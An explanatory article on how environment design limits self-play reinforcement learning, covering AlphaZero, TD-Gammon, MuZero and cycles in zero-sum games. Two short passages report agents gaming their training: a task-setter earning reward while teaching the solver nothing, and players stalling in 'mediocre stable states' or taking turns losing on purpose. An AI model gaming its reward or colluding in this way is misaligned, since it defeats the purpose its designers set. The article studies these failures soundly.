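# How the structure of training environments limits the behaviour that self-play can produce

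## Self-play and the parts of a training environment

Self-play is a method of training artificial agents in which a learner's opponents, partners or task-setters are copies of itself. Arthur Samuel experimented with it on a draughts program in the 1950s, and it later took programs to expert level at backgammon and past the best human players at Go and chess. It is useful because a copy is always available and always about as good as the learner, so nobody has to find a teacher. But someone still has to write the rules, decide which moves are allowed and define how the winner is determined, and those decisions limit what the training can produce.

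Most self-play is a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score rather than from examples of correct moves. The agent observes its situation, picks an action, receives a number called the reward and ends up in a new situation. Over many rounds, a training algorithm makes actions that tended to lead to high reward more likely. The agent's policy, now usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to pick actions from what it observes. The goal of training is to raise the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount, is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

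The environment is everything outside the policy that determines what the agent observes, which actions it can take, what those actions lead to and what reward it receives. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), a textbook, treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, so a robot's motors and sensors belong to the environment. The reward does too, even when the same machine computes it. A program that plays itself therefore does not score its own play unless someone builds the environment that way.

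### The parts of a game

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game, and noughts and crosses is an example. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) compares it symbol by symbol with the one-agent model and finds two differences: each player has its own set of actions and its own reward. In the plain version, every player sees the whole state. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the more general version, which adds a separate observation for each player.

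| Part | What it settles | In noughts and crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Who acts | Two, crosses and noughts |
| States | Every situation the game can be in | The contents of the nine squares, and whose turn it is |
| Actions | What each player may do in each state | Mark any empty square, on one's own turn only |
| Observations | What each player sees before choosing | The whole board |
| Transition rule | What follows from the present state and the players' actions, chance included | The mark appears and the turn passes; three in a row or a full board ends the game |
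| Rewards | What each player is paid at each step | 0 until the end, then +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw |
| Start and discount | Where play begins, and how much later rewards count | An empty board, crosses to move, no discount |

In the general definition, all players act at once. Turn-taking games fit this definition if the state includes whose turn it is, which is how *On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games* (2020) handles Go and chess. The definition can also exclude illegal moves by making each player's available actions a function of the state, as *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) does.

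Changing one part of the environment changes the game that the players are trained on. If the players can't see each other's marks, they have to guess where to block, even though the board and the scoring are the same. If both players receive +1 for a draw, neither has any reason to prefer winning.

### Who fills the other seats

*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2022) describes self-play as a loop with three separate inputs: an environment, a policy to train and a self-play scheme. The scheme consists of a pool of policies, a rule for drawing opponents from the pool before each episode (one game from start to finish), and a gate that determines afterwards whether the updated policy joins the pool and which older ones leave. Every policy in the pool must descend from the one in training.

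In the simplest scheme, the pool holds only the latest copy. AlphaZero, the chess, shogi and Go program described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), generated its training games this way. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, used the best player so far and replaced it only when a newer one won more than 55% of the games between them.

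Other schemes keep past copies of the learner as opponents. One that Zhang and colleagues describe has a parameter, δ, that sets how much to favour recent copies. When δ is 0, the learner plays all its past copies equally often, and when δ is 1, it plays only the most recent. Another scheme more often picks opponents that the learner tends to lose to. It is common to mix games against the latest copy with games against older ones. According to Hernandez and colleagues, the agents that reached superhuman play in the team video game Dota 2 played 80% of their games against the latest copy and 20% against older ones.

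Self-play can also train a population of policies side by side, not all with the same role. AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level at StarCraft II, trained "exploiters" only to beat particular policies in the population, so they did not need to play well against any others.

In asymmetric self-play the copies have different roles, and one sets tasks for the other. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, call the two roles Alice and Bob. Alice acts in the environment for a while and stops. Bob must then either undo what she did or, after a reset, repeat it. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, the rewards are

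R_B = −c·t_B and R_A = c·max(0, t_B − t_A),

where c is a scaling constant. If Bob fails, his time counts as whatever Alice left of the episode's step limit. Suppose the limit is 30. A task that costs Alice 5 steps and defeats Bob earns her 20c, and one that costs her 12 steps and defeats him earns only 6c. Her best task is the simplest one he cannot yet do.

One test of this used a corridor of 25 positions. When Alice moved at random, Bob improved at first, but his performance later suffered because he never encountered a long trek. When Alice learned too, her tasks grew longer as Bob got better, and he ended up performing as well as a method that gives an explicit bonus for visiting rarely seen positions.

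### What comes from outside

Silver and colleagues say that AlphaZero started with no domain knowledge except the rules of the game. That is a fair description, but the knowledge they list under "the rules" is extensive. The program used the rules to simulate the position after each move, to tell when a game had ended and to score it. The designers also based the encoding of boards and moves on the rules, and scaled the exploration noise to the typical number of legal moves. They stopped chess and shogi games that ran past a maximum length and counted them as draws, which was a decision about training rather than a rule of chess.

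Self-play with a pool of past copies or a population needs all of this as well, since those schemes change only who the other player is. Alice and Bob's rewards come from counting steps, with no outside score, but they still need an environment that someone can reset or that Bob can run backwards, a step limit, and a test of whether Bob has reached the target state. Designers sometimes add other parts, such as the penalty for undesirable goals described in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (2024), which people can write by hand to steer the kind of goal Alice sets. Language agents that write their own exercises also need parts like these. Those in *Explorer-Zero* (2026) train without human-written tasks, but with environment resets and a rule that checks results against a reference state.

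So what exactly do the copies contribute? A result that Garrido-Merchán states gives a fairly sharp answer. Hold everyone else's policy still, and a player in a Markov game faces an ordinary one-player problem, with the others absorbed into the transition rule:

P_i(s′ | s, a_i) = Σ π(a_others | s) · P(s′ | s, a_i, a_others).

The left side is the probability that the learner lands in state s′ after taking action a_i in state s. The right side is a sum over the others' possible actions, weighted by their policies π. The learner's reward is averaged over the others' actions in the same way. In self-play, π changes as the copies improve, which makes the learner's problem harder. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020) says this is why the learner gets its examples in order from easy to hard. P, the legal actions and the reward function do not change, so the environment still determines what counts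 as difficult.

In their analysis of Alice and Bob, Sukhbaatar and colleagues assume a finite environment without chance, policies stored as lookup tables, starting positions that cover every state, and either resets or perfect reversibility. Suppose training reaches a point where neither Alice nor Bob can do better by changing policy alone. Alice must then be getting no reward, since Bob could do better by speeding up on any task that rewarded her. Bob must also take the quickest route between any two states, because otherwise Alice could gain reward by setting a route he was slow on. Bob has then completely mastered moving around the environment, which in the corridor means only walking up and down.

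The question is which behaviours training against copies can produce in a given environment, and which changes to the environment would allow others. The answer may differ between environments. For Go and chess, *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) expects self-play to explore the rules thoroughly enough for superhuman play, given enough computing power and a large enough model. It argues that when one copy sets problems for another, a clever enough setter has strategies that earn it high reward but teach the solver nothing useful.

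### Three ways for a behaviour to be missing

When a trained agent never does something, the environment may make it impossible. AlphaZero, for example, could not have learned to offer a draw as human chess players can, because each of its 4,672 codes for a move names a square and a way of moving the piece on it, and the program sets the probability of illegal moves to zero. In the 2020 preprint of their paper, Hernandez and colleagues point out that an agent cannot follow a policy outside its own policy space, and that a pool descended from one learner never leaves that space either. Missing observations have the same effect as missing actions, since a policy cannot respond to information it does not receive.

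Other behaviour is possible but earns no extra reward. Suppose a game of noughts and crosses has crosses in the top-left and top-middle squares, noughts in the middle-left and middle-right, and crosses to move. Completing the top row wins at once. Taking the centre also wins, one turn later, because it threatens three lines and noughts can block only one. Both moves lead to a reward of +1, the only standard the player is trained on, so training does not favour the quick win. A discount of 0.9 per move would favour it, because the slow win would then be worth 0.81.

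Training can also fail to find behaviour that the environment rewards. Garrido-Merchán works through a small game in which two players each choose one of three actions and receive the same payoff, which depends on both choices.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Play A** | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| **Play B** | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| **Play C** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The best joint choice is A and A, which scores 10. Early in training, though, each learner's partner is still choosing at random, and against a random partner A averages −3.33, B averages −4.67 and C averages 1.33. Each learner therefore chooses C more often, which makes C even better for the other, and the pair settles on C and C, which scores 4.

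The learning algorithm is part of the cause, and some methods address this problem by discounting bad early outcomes or starting from optimistic estimates. But the environment also contributes. Replacing the two −20s with 0 raises A's average against a random partner to 3.33, the highest of the three, so the same naive learners move towards the 10. This change leaves the best outcome the same and removes only the penalties for missing it while learning.

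The three cases look alike from the outside, because in each the agent does not show the behaviour. One way to tell them apart is to code the behaviour by hand and see whether the agent's score changes. If the behaviour cannot be coded, the available actions or observations rule it out. If the score stays the same, the behaviour does not affect the reward. If the score rises, training failed to find a behaviour that the reward favours.

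With several players, this test needs care because each player's score depends on what the others do. In the three-action game, a player who switches to A while the partner stays on C drops from 4 to 0, and the players reach the score of 10 only if both switch. Similarly, two perfect copies draw every game of noughts and crosses, so a move that sets a trap for beginners scores no better between them than any other drawing move, although it would often win against a beginner.

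## How playing against copies produces improvement

A copy is always an equal opponent, but two equally bad players could play each other forever without getting better. Improvement requires a source of better moves than the policy would choose by itself. In AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, that source is a search that tries out continuations before every move. The network learns to pick the moves the search picked, and the improved network makes the next search better.

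### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero uses a single neural network with two outputs. For a position s, it gives p, a list of probabilities for the possible moves, and v, an estimate between −1 and 1 of the final result for the player whose turn it is. The network's weights start random, so neither output is informative at first.

Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the version used in AlphaGo Zero, most of which AlphaZero kept. For every move a from a position s in the tree, the search stores the number of times it has tried the move, N(s,a), the average value it found below that move, Q(s,a), and the network's original probability for it, P(s,a). Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly takes the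 move with the highest

Q(s,a) + k · P(s,a) · √(total visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s,a)),

where k is a constant that sets how much to explore. The part after the plus sign is a bonus for moves that the network likes and the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as the visits to a move add up, so the search starts with the network's favourites and shifts towards whatever turns out well. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search works that value into the averages for the moves that led there. If the simulation reaches the end of a game, the rules supply the real result instead. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in training, and AlphaZero ran 800.

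The program then turns the visit counts into new move probabilities, π, with each move's probability proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is its visit count. When τ, the temperature, is 1, a move that received 80% of the visits gets a probability of 80%. As τ approaches 0, the probability of the most visited move approaches 1. AlphaGo Zero used a temperature of 1 for the first 30 moves of each game, to get a variety of positions, and then one close to 0.

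The program plays both sides this way until the game ends and the rules give the result, z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Each position in the game becomes a training example made up of s, π and z, with z taken from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The term (z − v)² is the squared error of the predicted result. The cross-entropy, −π·log p, is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search. The term c‖θ‖², with c set to 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero, penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games. The updated network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats.

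### One position through search and update

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with v = 0.1. Let k be 1. For simplicity, suppose also that every evaluation below A is −0.1 and every evaluation below B is 0.5, from the point of view of the player choosing the move.

The search tries A, which the network rates highest, and gets a value of −0.1. For the next simulation, A scores −0.1 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.2, while B, still untried, scores 0 + 0.3 × 1/1 = 0.3. The search tries B, gets 0.5 and stays with B for four more simulations. By then A's bonus has grown enough that the search visits A once more before returning to B. After ten simulations, A has 2 visits, B has 8 and C has none. With a temperature of 1, π is (0.2, 0.8, 0).

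Suppose the program plays B and wins, so z = 1. The squared error in the predicted result adds (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 to the loss, and the cross-entropy adds 1.07. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the network's raw score for each move is p − π, which is 0.4 for A, −0.5 for B and 0.1 for C. The update therefore lowers the scores for A and C, raises the score for B and moves v towards 1. If it changed the move probabilities to 0.5, 0.42 and 0.08, and v to 0.2, the squared error would fall to 0.64 and the cross-entropy to 0.83. A real update averages over thousands of positions, so a single example has much less effect.

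If the player had lost after B, v would have moved down, but p would still have moved towards B, because π comes from the search and not from the result. The result affects the choice of moves only later, when the corrected value estimates feed into new searches. The search can therefore also reinforce bad moves. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that search improves the policy as long as its value estimates are accurate enough. If the 0.5 for B was a mistake, the network has learned to make that mistake more often, and correcting it takes the results of finished games. Those results come from the rules, so they can give the network information it did not already contain.

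Move C might be the best of the three, but a search of ten simulations never tries it. With these numbers, the search would need a little over thirty. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) explains this behaviour more generally by showing that AlphaZero's visit counts approximately solve a problem that balances raising the expected value against a penalty for moving away from the network's probabilities. AlphaGo Zero mixed random noise into the probabilities at the current position, with a weight of 25%, to stop the network from ruling out good moves too early.

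### How far the loop went in Go, chess and shogi

| Program and game | Training time | Self-play games | Result in a 100-game match |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network, Go | 3 days | 4.9 million | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network, Go | 40 days | 29 million | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |
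| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 34 hours | 21 million | 60–40 against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had trained for several months. AlphaGo Zero overtook it after 36 hours of training. AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and had hand-made features. Stockfish was a champion chess program, and Elmo was a champion shogi program. AlphaZero's short training times depended on the 5,000 specialised chips that Silver and colleagues used to generate its games.

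Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from search. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues rated players on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of the time. The full program, with search, had a rating of 5,185, while the same network playing its most probable move without search had a rating of 3,055. The network alone was therefore close to AlphaGo Fan, which used search to beat the European champion in 2015 and had a rating of 3,144. The network had learned a lot from training, but search still made the program much stronger, so the network could still learn from the search results.

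DeepMind also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves of human experts. This network predicted human moves better than the self-taught one, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero also learned the game in a different order from people. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, late in its training.

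### Why an equal opponent helps

If a player is almost certain to win, a win gives little information about whether it played well. The variance of a win-or-lose result is proportional to w(1 − w), where w is the probability of winning. This variance is largest at w = ½ and falls to zero as w approaches 0 or 1.

A learner that gains 35 Elo points goes from winning 50% of its games against a fixed opponent to winning 55%. If it was already winning 99%, the same gain takes it only to 99.2%. The number of games needed to detect a small gain in strength is proportional to 1/(w(1 − w)), where w is the win rate, so it takes about 25 times as many games at 99% as at 50%. A very strong opponent causes the same problem, because the learner almost always loses whether or not it has improved.

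The same expression appears in research on language models that learn from tasks marked right or wrong. Some of these training methods have the model attempt each task several times and compare the attempts. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) points out that a group of G attempts gives no signal if all succeed or all fail, which happens with probability w^G + (1 − w)^G. For eight attempts, that is under 1% of groups when w is 0.5 and 92% when w is 0.99. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the speed of learning under one such method and finds it proportional to [w(1 − w)]^(3/2), which also peaks at even odds.

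In self-play, the learner's chance of winning, w, stays near ½ without adjustment because the opponent improves along with the learner. Self-play can still stop producing improvement when results become predictable. Perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, so the result is as predictable as a certain win. Games between equals also reach positions where the outcome is already decided. AlphaGo Zero saved computation by resigning when its estimated chance of winning fell low enough, but it played on in 10% of games to check that it was not resigning games it could have won.

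### The dispute over TD-Gammon

AlphaGo Zero combined search, a large network and many games, so it is hard to tell how much the game itself contributed. An argument over an earlier program, TD-Gammon, was about the same question.

Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, trained networks to play backgammon against themselves with hardly any search. The network estimated White's chance of winning from a given position. After each dice roll, the program tried every legal move and played the one that led to the best estimate for the side to move. Temporal difference learning adjusted each estimate towards the next one, and the final estimate towards the actual result, 1 if White won and 0 if Black won. Starting from random weights and a plain description of the board, the networks reached a fairly strong intermediate level and beat comparable networks trained on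 expert examples. Tesauro later added hand-made features and a deeper search, and the resulting program, TD-Gammon, played at world master level.

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, argued that the learning method was not the main reason for this success. They tested this by replacing the method with a much cruder one. Their network had 3,980 weights, all starting at zero. In each generation, they added random noise to the current champion's weights to make a mutant, then played the two against each other. The games came in pairs, with the same dice and the sides swapped, so that identical players would win one each. At first the mutant had to win three games out of four, later five out of six, and then seven out of eight. If it did, the champion's weights moved 5% of the way towards the mutant's. Training used no error signal for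 individual positions and did not involve predicting results.

Against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences, the champion won no games at first, about 33% after 20,000 generations and 40% after 100,000. Pollack and Blair's best players won about 45%. The results were sensitive to the schedule for raising the winning requirement. When Pollack and Blair repeated the run ten times with the same schedule, only one player was competitive. All ten were competitive when the requirement rose only if more than 15% of challengers were succeeding.

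They then compared self-play with training against a fixed opponent, which directly tests the argument about even odds. Against a weak opponent, learning was fast while the learner won about half its games and slowed as it won more. Against a strong opponent, learning started slowly and sped up as the win rate rose towards 50%. Training against the current champion worked better than training against any of the fixed opponents. Each curve averaged only four runs, but the pattern is what the arithmetic predicts.

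Pollack and Blair gave several reasons why backgammon suits this kind of learning. The dice take players into positions they would not choose to explore. Draws are impossible, and even random play eventually ends the game. The lead also changes hands easily. Pollack and Blair took positions from their best-known network's games against itself, played each one out with 200 different sequences of dice, and found that the chance of winning usually stayed between about 15% and 85% for as long as the two sides' pieces could still block or hit each other. An early mistake therefore rarely settles the game. In Monopoly, by contrast, an early lead in buying property tends to grow.

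They also described how self-play can stall in what they called "mediocre stable states". The champion keeps its weights as long as the mutant can't exploit its weaknesses, so it can do well by narrowing the game, for example by steering towards draws or always playing in the same style. Two players might also take turns losing on purpose. Backgammon's dice and lack of draws make these arrangements harder to keep up.

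Tesauro replied in the same journal issue with *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998). He played his 1992 networks against Pubeval for 10,000 games each, which neither side had done before. The networks with 10, 20 and 40 hidden units (internal processing units) won 50.7%, 55.7% and 60.2% of their games. The 20-unit network was nearly identical in design to Pollack and Blair's, so the fair comparison is its 55.7% against their 40–45%. Tesauro estimated the difference at 400 to 550 rating points, about the gap between an average human player and a world-class one.

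He also repeated their experiment and reached at most 41%. The weights were still very small when progress stopped, and with small weights a network of this kind can do little more than add up its inputs. He hypothesised that hill-climbing had found only a linear evaluation. Pubeval is built from two linear evaluations, so a network that made proper use of its hidden units should have beaten it.

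I think Tesauro's numbers settle the narrower question: hill-climbing did not match temporal difference learning.

The broader claim about the game has stronger support. Random mutation raised a network's win rate against a reasonable opponent from zero to about 40%. Tesauro called it surprising that the approach worked at all, but he got nearly the same figure. Neither side ran the same method on a game without dice, so the experiments do not show how much the dice contributed. AlphaGo Zero later showed that self-play can succeed without dice if the training adds variety in other ways, such as noise and randomly drawn opening moves.

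### What the loop needs from its environment

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game as an exact simulator. If the simulator is wrong, the search can settle on a move that looks good only because of the error, and the network then learns that move. If there is no simulator, the program has to learn from the games it actually plays, without looking ahead.

The loop also needs fast restarts. AlphaZero played 44 million chess games in nine hours, or more than 1,300 new games per second. If a single robot needed ten minutes to play and reset each game, AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games would take it 93 years. The search needs fast restarts too, because every simulation starts again from the current position. With slow restarts, the method can still work in principle, but it gets far too little experience. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) points out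 that even in board games, starting every game from the empty board is inefficient. Some researchers therefore start games from later positions and gradually move the start back towards the beginning, which speeds up early training.

Games have to end because the outcome, z, is known only then. Tesauro noted that backgammon between skilled humans takes about 50 to 60 steps, while random players can need hundreds or even thousands. Go games also needed a guaranteed ending, so AlphaGo Zero stopped them after 722 moves and used Tromp-Taylor scoring, since the scoring people use is not well defined before the players have settled their boundaries. In a task with no end, the learner has to train its estimates partly on its own later estimates. These estimates can agree with one another and still be wrong, unless rewards along the way correct them.

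Finally, the result must be unambiguous. If a referee names the wrong winner in a random fraction e of games, a move that wins with probability w earns (1 − 2e)(2w − 1) on average, instead of 2w − 1. The best move still earns the most as long as e is below one half, but the differences between moves shrink, so the learner needs more games. Errors that consistently favour certain positions do more damage, because training then steers play towards those positions.

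Go meets all four conditions. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, describes it as having deterministic rules and a single reward at the end, for winning or losing. But meeting the conditions does not guarantee perfect play. Kong, Ram and Yu, in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, tested AlphaZero on Connect Four and on Chomp, a game of taking squares from a grid, because exact solutions let them check every move. With plain self-play, AlphaZero played both games strongly but did not stay on the optimal line in either, missing moves that the environment allowed and rewarded. Adding training targets taken from the exact solutions made its play perfect in full games on one Chomp board and better, though still imperfect, in Connect Four.

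### What MuZero's learned model replaces

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, which searches without a simulator. A network turns the current position into a list of numbers, called a hidden state. For each move the search considers, the network predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward, and from the new state it predicts move probabilities and a value. The hidden state only has to make those predictions correct, so it doesn't have to represent the board accurately.

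| What the program needs | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| The next position during search | Rules | Learned model |
| Legal moves at the current position | Rules | Rules |
| Legal moves further into the search | Rules | Learned from which moves occur in games |
| The end of a game during search | Rules, with the true result | Learned value estimate |
| Games to learn from | Played under the real rules | Played under the real rules |
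| The final result in board games | Rules | Rules |

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. In Go, searching with its learned model worked as well as searching with an exact simulator, even at ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. The learned model therefore removes the need for an exact simulator during search, but training still requires millions of games played under the real rules, which exclude illegal moves and determine the winner. The designers also used their knowledge of the rules when they gave the chess network the last 100 board positions so that it could predict draws correctly.

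In Atari video games, MuZero's performance levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that its learned model was less accurate there than in Go. These are single-player games, so they test the search and the model but not self-play. MuZero could learn before an Atari game ended, using the points scored over several steps plus an estimate of the points to come. A variant that went back over old games with its latest network learned from 200 million frames, compared with 20 billion for the main version, but its median score was also lower, at 731% of the human level compared with 2,041%.

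MuZero does not directly address games with hidden information. In these games, a program cannot simulate the future even with a perfect copy of the rules, because it does not know the current position. In Stratego, for example, players cannot see the identities of each other's pieces. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that reached a vastly superhuman level for a few thousand dollars, using self-play and search methods developed for hidden information. Ataraxos uses a second network to estimate what the hidden pieces are, so that its search can start from plausible positions. According to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), it trained on 163 million games against itself and beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 games to one,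 with four draws.

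## Two-player zero-sum games and the problem of cycles

A program that beats the best human player may still lose to someone else, and a new version that beats the previous one may lose to an older one. For two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, game theory has a standard that covers every possible opponent.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

Let A be a table of payoffs to the first player, with a row for each of that player's strategies and a column for each of the second player's. Players may also choose at random, with probabilities p over the rows and q over the columns, so the first player's average payoff is pᵀAq. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, is

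max_p min_q pᵀAq = min_q max_p pᵀAq = v.

On the left, the first player announces p and the second picks the q that is worst for the first player. On the right, the second player announces q and the first picks the best reply. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who had to announce a single move first would lose to the best reply. By the theorem, announcing first is no disadvantage if players can announce probabilities instead. The number v is called the value of the game, and it is 0 in any game whose rules are the same for both players.

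A strategy that reaches the maximum on the left earns at least v on average against every opponent, including those that training never produced. Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee:

exploitability(p) = v − min_q pᵀAq.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a strategy's exploitability as the amount that the best possible opponent earns against it above the minimax value. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of 0.

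At an equilibrium, an opponent cannot gain by switching strategy, so in a zero-sum game the switch cannot lower the player's payoff. In other games, a switch can hurt the player even when the opponent gains nothing. In the three-action game from earlier, for example, both players choosing A is an equilibrium worth 10 to each, but a player who chooses A while the partner chooses B gets −20.

The guarantee is only a minimum. A player who chooses rock, paper and scissors with equal probability breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, although always playing paper would win every game.

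### Answering the latest copy, or all of them

Self-play can cycle in rock-paper-scissors when each new copy is the best response to the one before it. If the first copy always plays rock, the second always plays paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. The fourth copy is identical to the first, but the training record looks like uninterrupted progress because every copy beats its predecessor in every game. If a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, every copy has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible.

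In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each new copy is the best response to the average of all the copies so far. The table shows the sequence of copies, starting with one that plays rock. When two moves are equally good against the average, the new copy plays the one its predecessor did not play.

| Copies so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
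| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.11 |
| 99 | 34 | 32 | 33 | 0.01 |

After t copies, the exploitability of the average is exactly 1/t. Less convenient tie-breaking rules slow this decline, but the average still approaches one third each.

The individual copies never improve, however. The 99th still plays a single move and loses every game to an opponent who plays the move that beats it. Only the average of the copies avoids this weakness, so a designer has to keep the old copies and draw one at random for each game, or train another network to imitate the mixture.

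### A ranking plus cycles

Most games combine a ladder of skill with cycles like those in rock-paper-scissors. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) showed how to separate the two. For any two agents v and w, let φ(v, w) be the probability that v beats w, minus one half. A game is transitive if every agent v has a rating f(v) such that φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w) for every opponent w. It is cyclic if every agent's φ averages to zero over all opponents, so that its wins against some are balanced by losses to others. Every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

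An agent's rating is its average φ against all the agents, including itself. Suppose X beats Y in 90% of games, Y beats Z in 90%, and Z beats X in 60%. The ratings are then 0.1 for X, 0 for Y and −0.1 for Z.

| Pairing | Win rate | φ | Difference in ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 90% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Y against Z | 90% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Z against X | 60% | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

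Self-play that starts at Z moves to Y and then to X, gaining rating each time. Only Z beats X, so the next step returns to Z, which wins 60% of its games against X but has none of the rating gained in training. As Balduzzi and colleagues put it, self-play assumes transitivity, meaning that a copy that beats the latest version will also beat the earlier ones.

The ranking depends on which agents are in the set and how much each one counts. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which applies the idea to preferences between language models' answers, proves that the split is unique when all agents count equally. But if Z counted ten times as much as X or Y, Y would have the highest rating. The cycles can also depend on the agents' design, because φ compares agents that a particular network can represent, and agents built on a different network may form different cycles under the same rules.

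The disc game is the cyclic extreme. Each agent is a point on a disc, and φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. The best answer to any agent away from the centre is the point on the rim a quarter-turn clockwise from it, so four best answers in a row bring an agent on the rim back to where it started. The centre ties with every agent, but no sequence of best answers from the rim reaches it. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real zero-sum games lie between this extreme and a pure ranking.

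### How large a population has to be

Training against a single opponent can go in circles, which a large enough group of opponents might prevent. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the group can be smaller as players get better. They pictured the games people enjoy as spinning tops, where height represents skill and width represents the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. These games are narrow at the bottom, where players lose to almost everyone, wide in the middle and narrow again at the top.

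"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" (Czarnecki et al., 2020) proves that the cycles at intermediate skill levels can be enormous. The proof relies on players passing information through their moves before the result is settled. Each strategy is given a number, which it spells out in its early moves while reading the opponent's. Both sides then look up who is supposed to win, and the designated loser loses on purpose. If there is time to send n bits, 2ⁿ strategies can have any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle through all of them. Noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, which gives a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

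No population could cover that cycle, but strategies that throw games on purpose are mediocre. To study how large a population training needs in practice, Czarnecki and colleagues used a simplified model that sorts strategies into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and all cycles lie within layers. Training repeatedly replaces the oldest member of a fixed-size population with a strategy that beats every current member. If the strongest member starts above the widest layer, training is guaranteed to reach the top as long as the population is at least as large as that member's layer. If it starts lower, the population must be at least as large as the widest layer.

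Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move, dynamite, that beats the other three. A population of one can cycle through the lower layer (rock, paper and scissors) forever if training always finds the weakest improvement. A population of rock and paper cannot, because only dynamite beats both. The theorem's bound here is three members, so the bound is sufficient but not always necessary.

To test the idea, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 agents for each of a range of games, mostly by varying the depth and random seed of standard search programs, and included agents that tried to lose. They sorted the agents into clusters by repeatedly finding an equilibrium mixture and removing the agents in it. In the nine real games, the clusters were largest at middling skill. They also ran a simple training process that always picked the weakest agent able to beat the current population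 on average. Small populations cycled, while those above a critical size reached the strongest agents in almost all experiments, though no population size was enough in the disc game.

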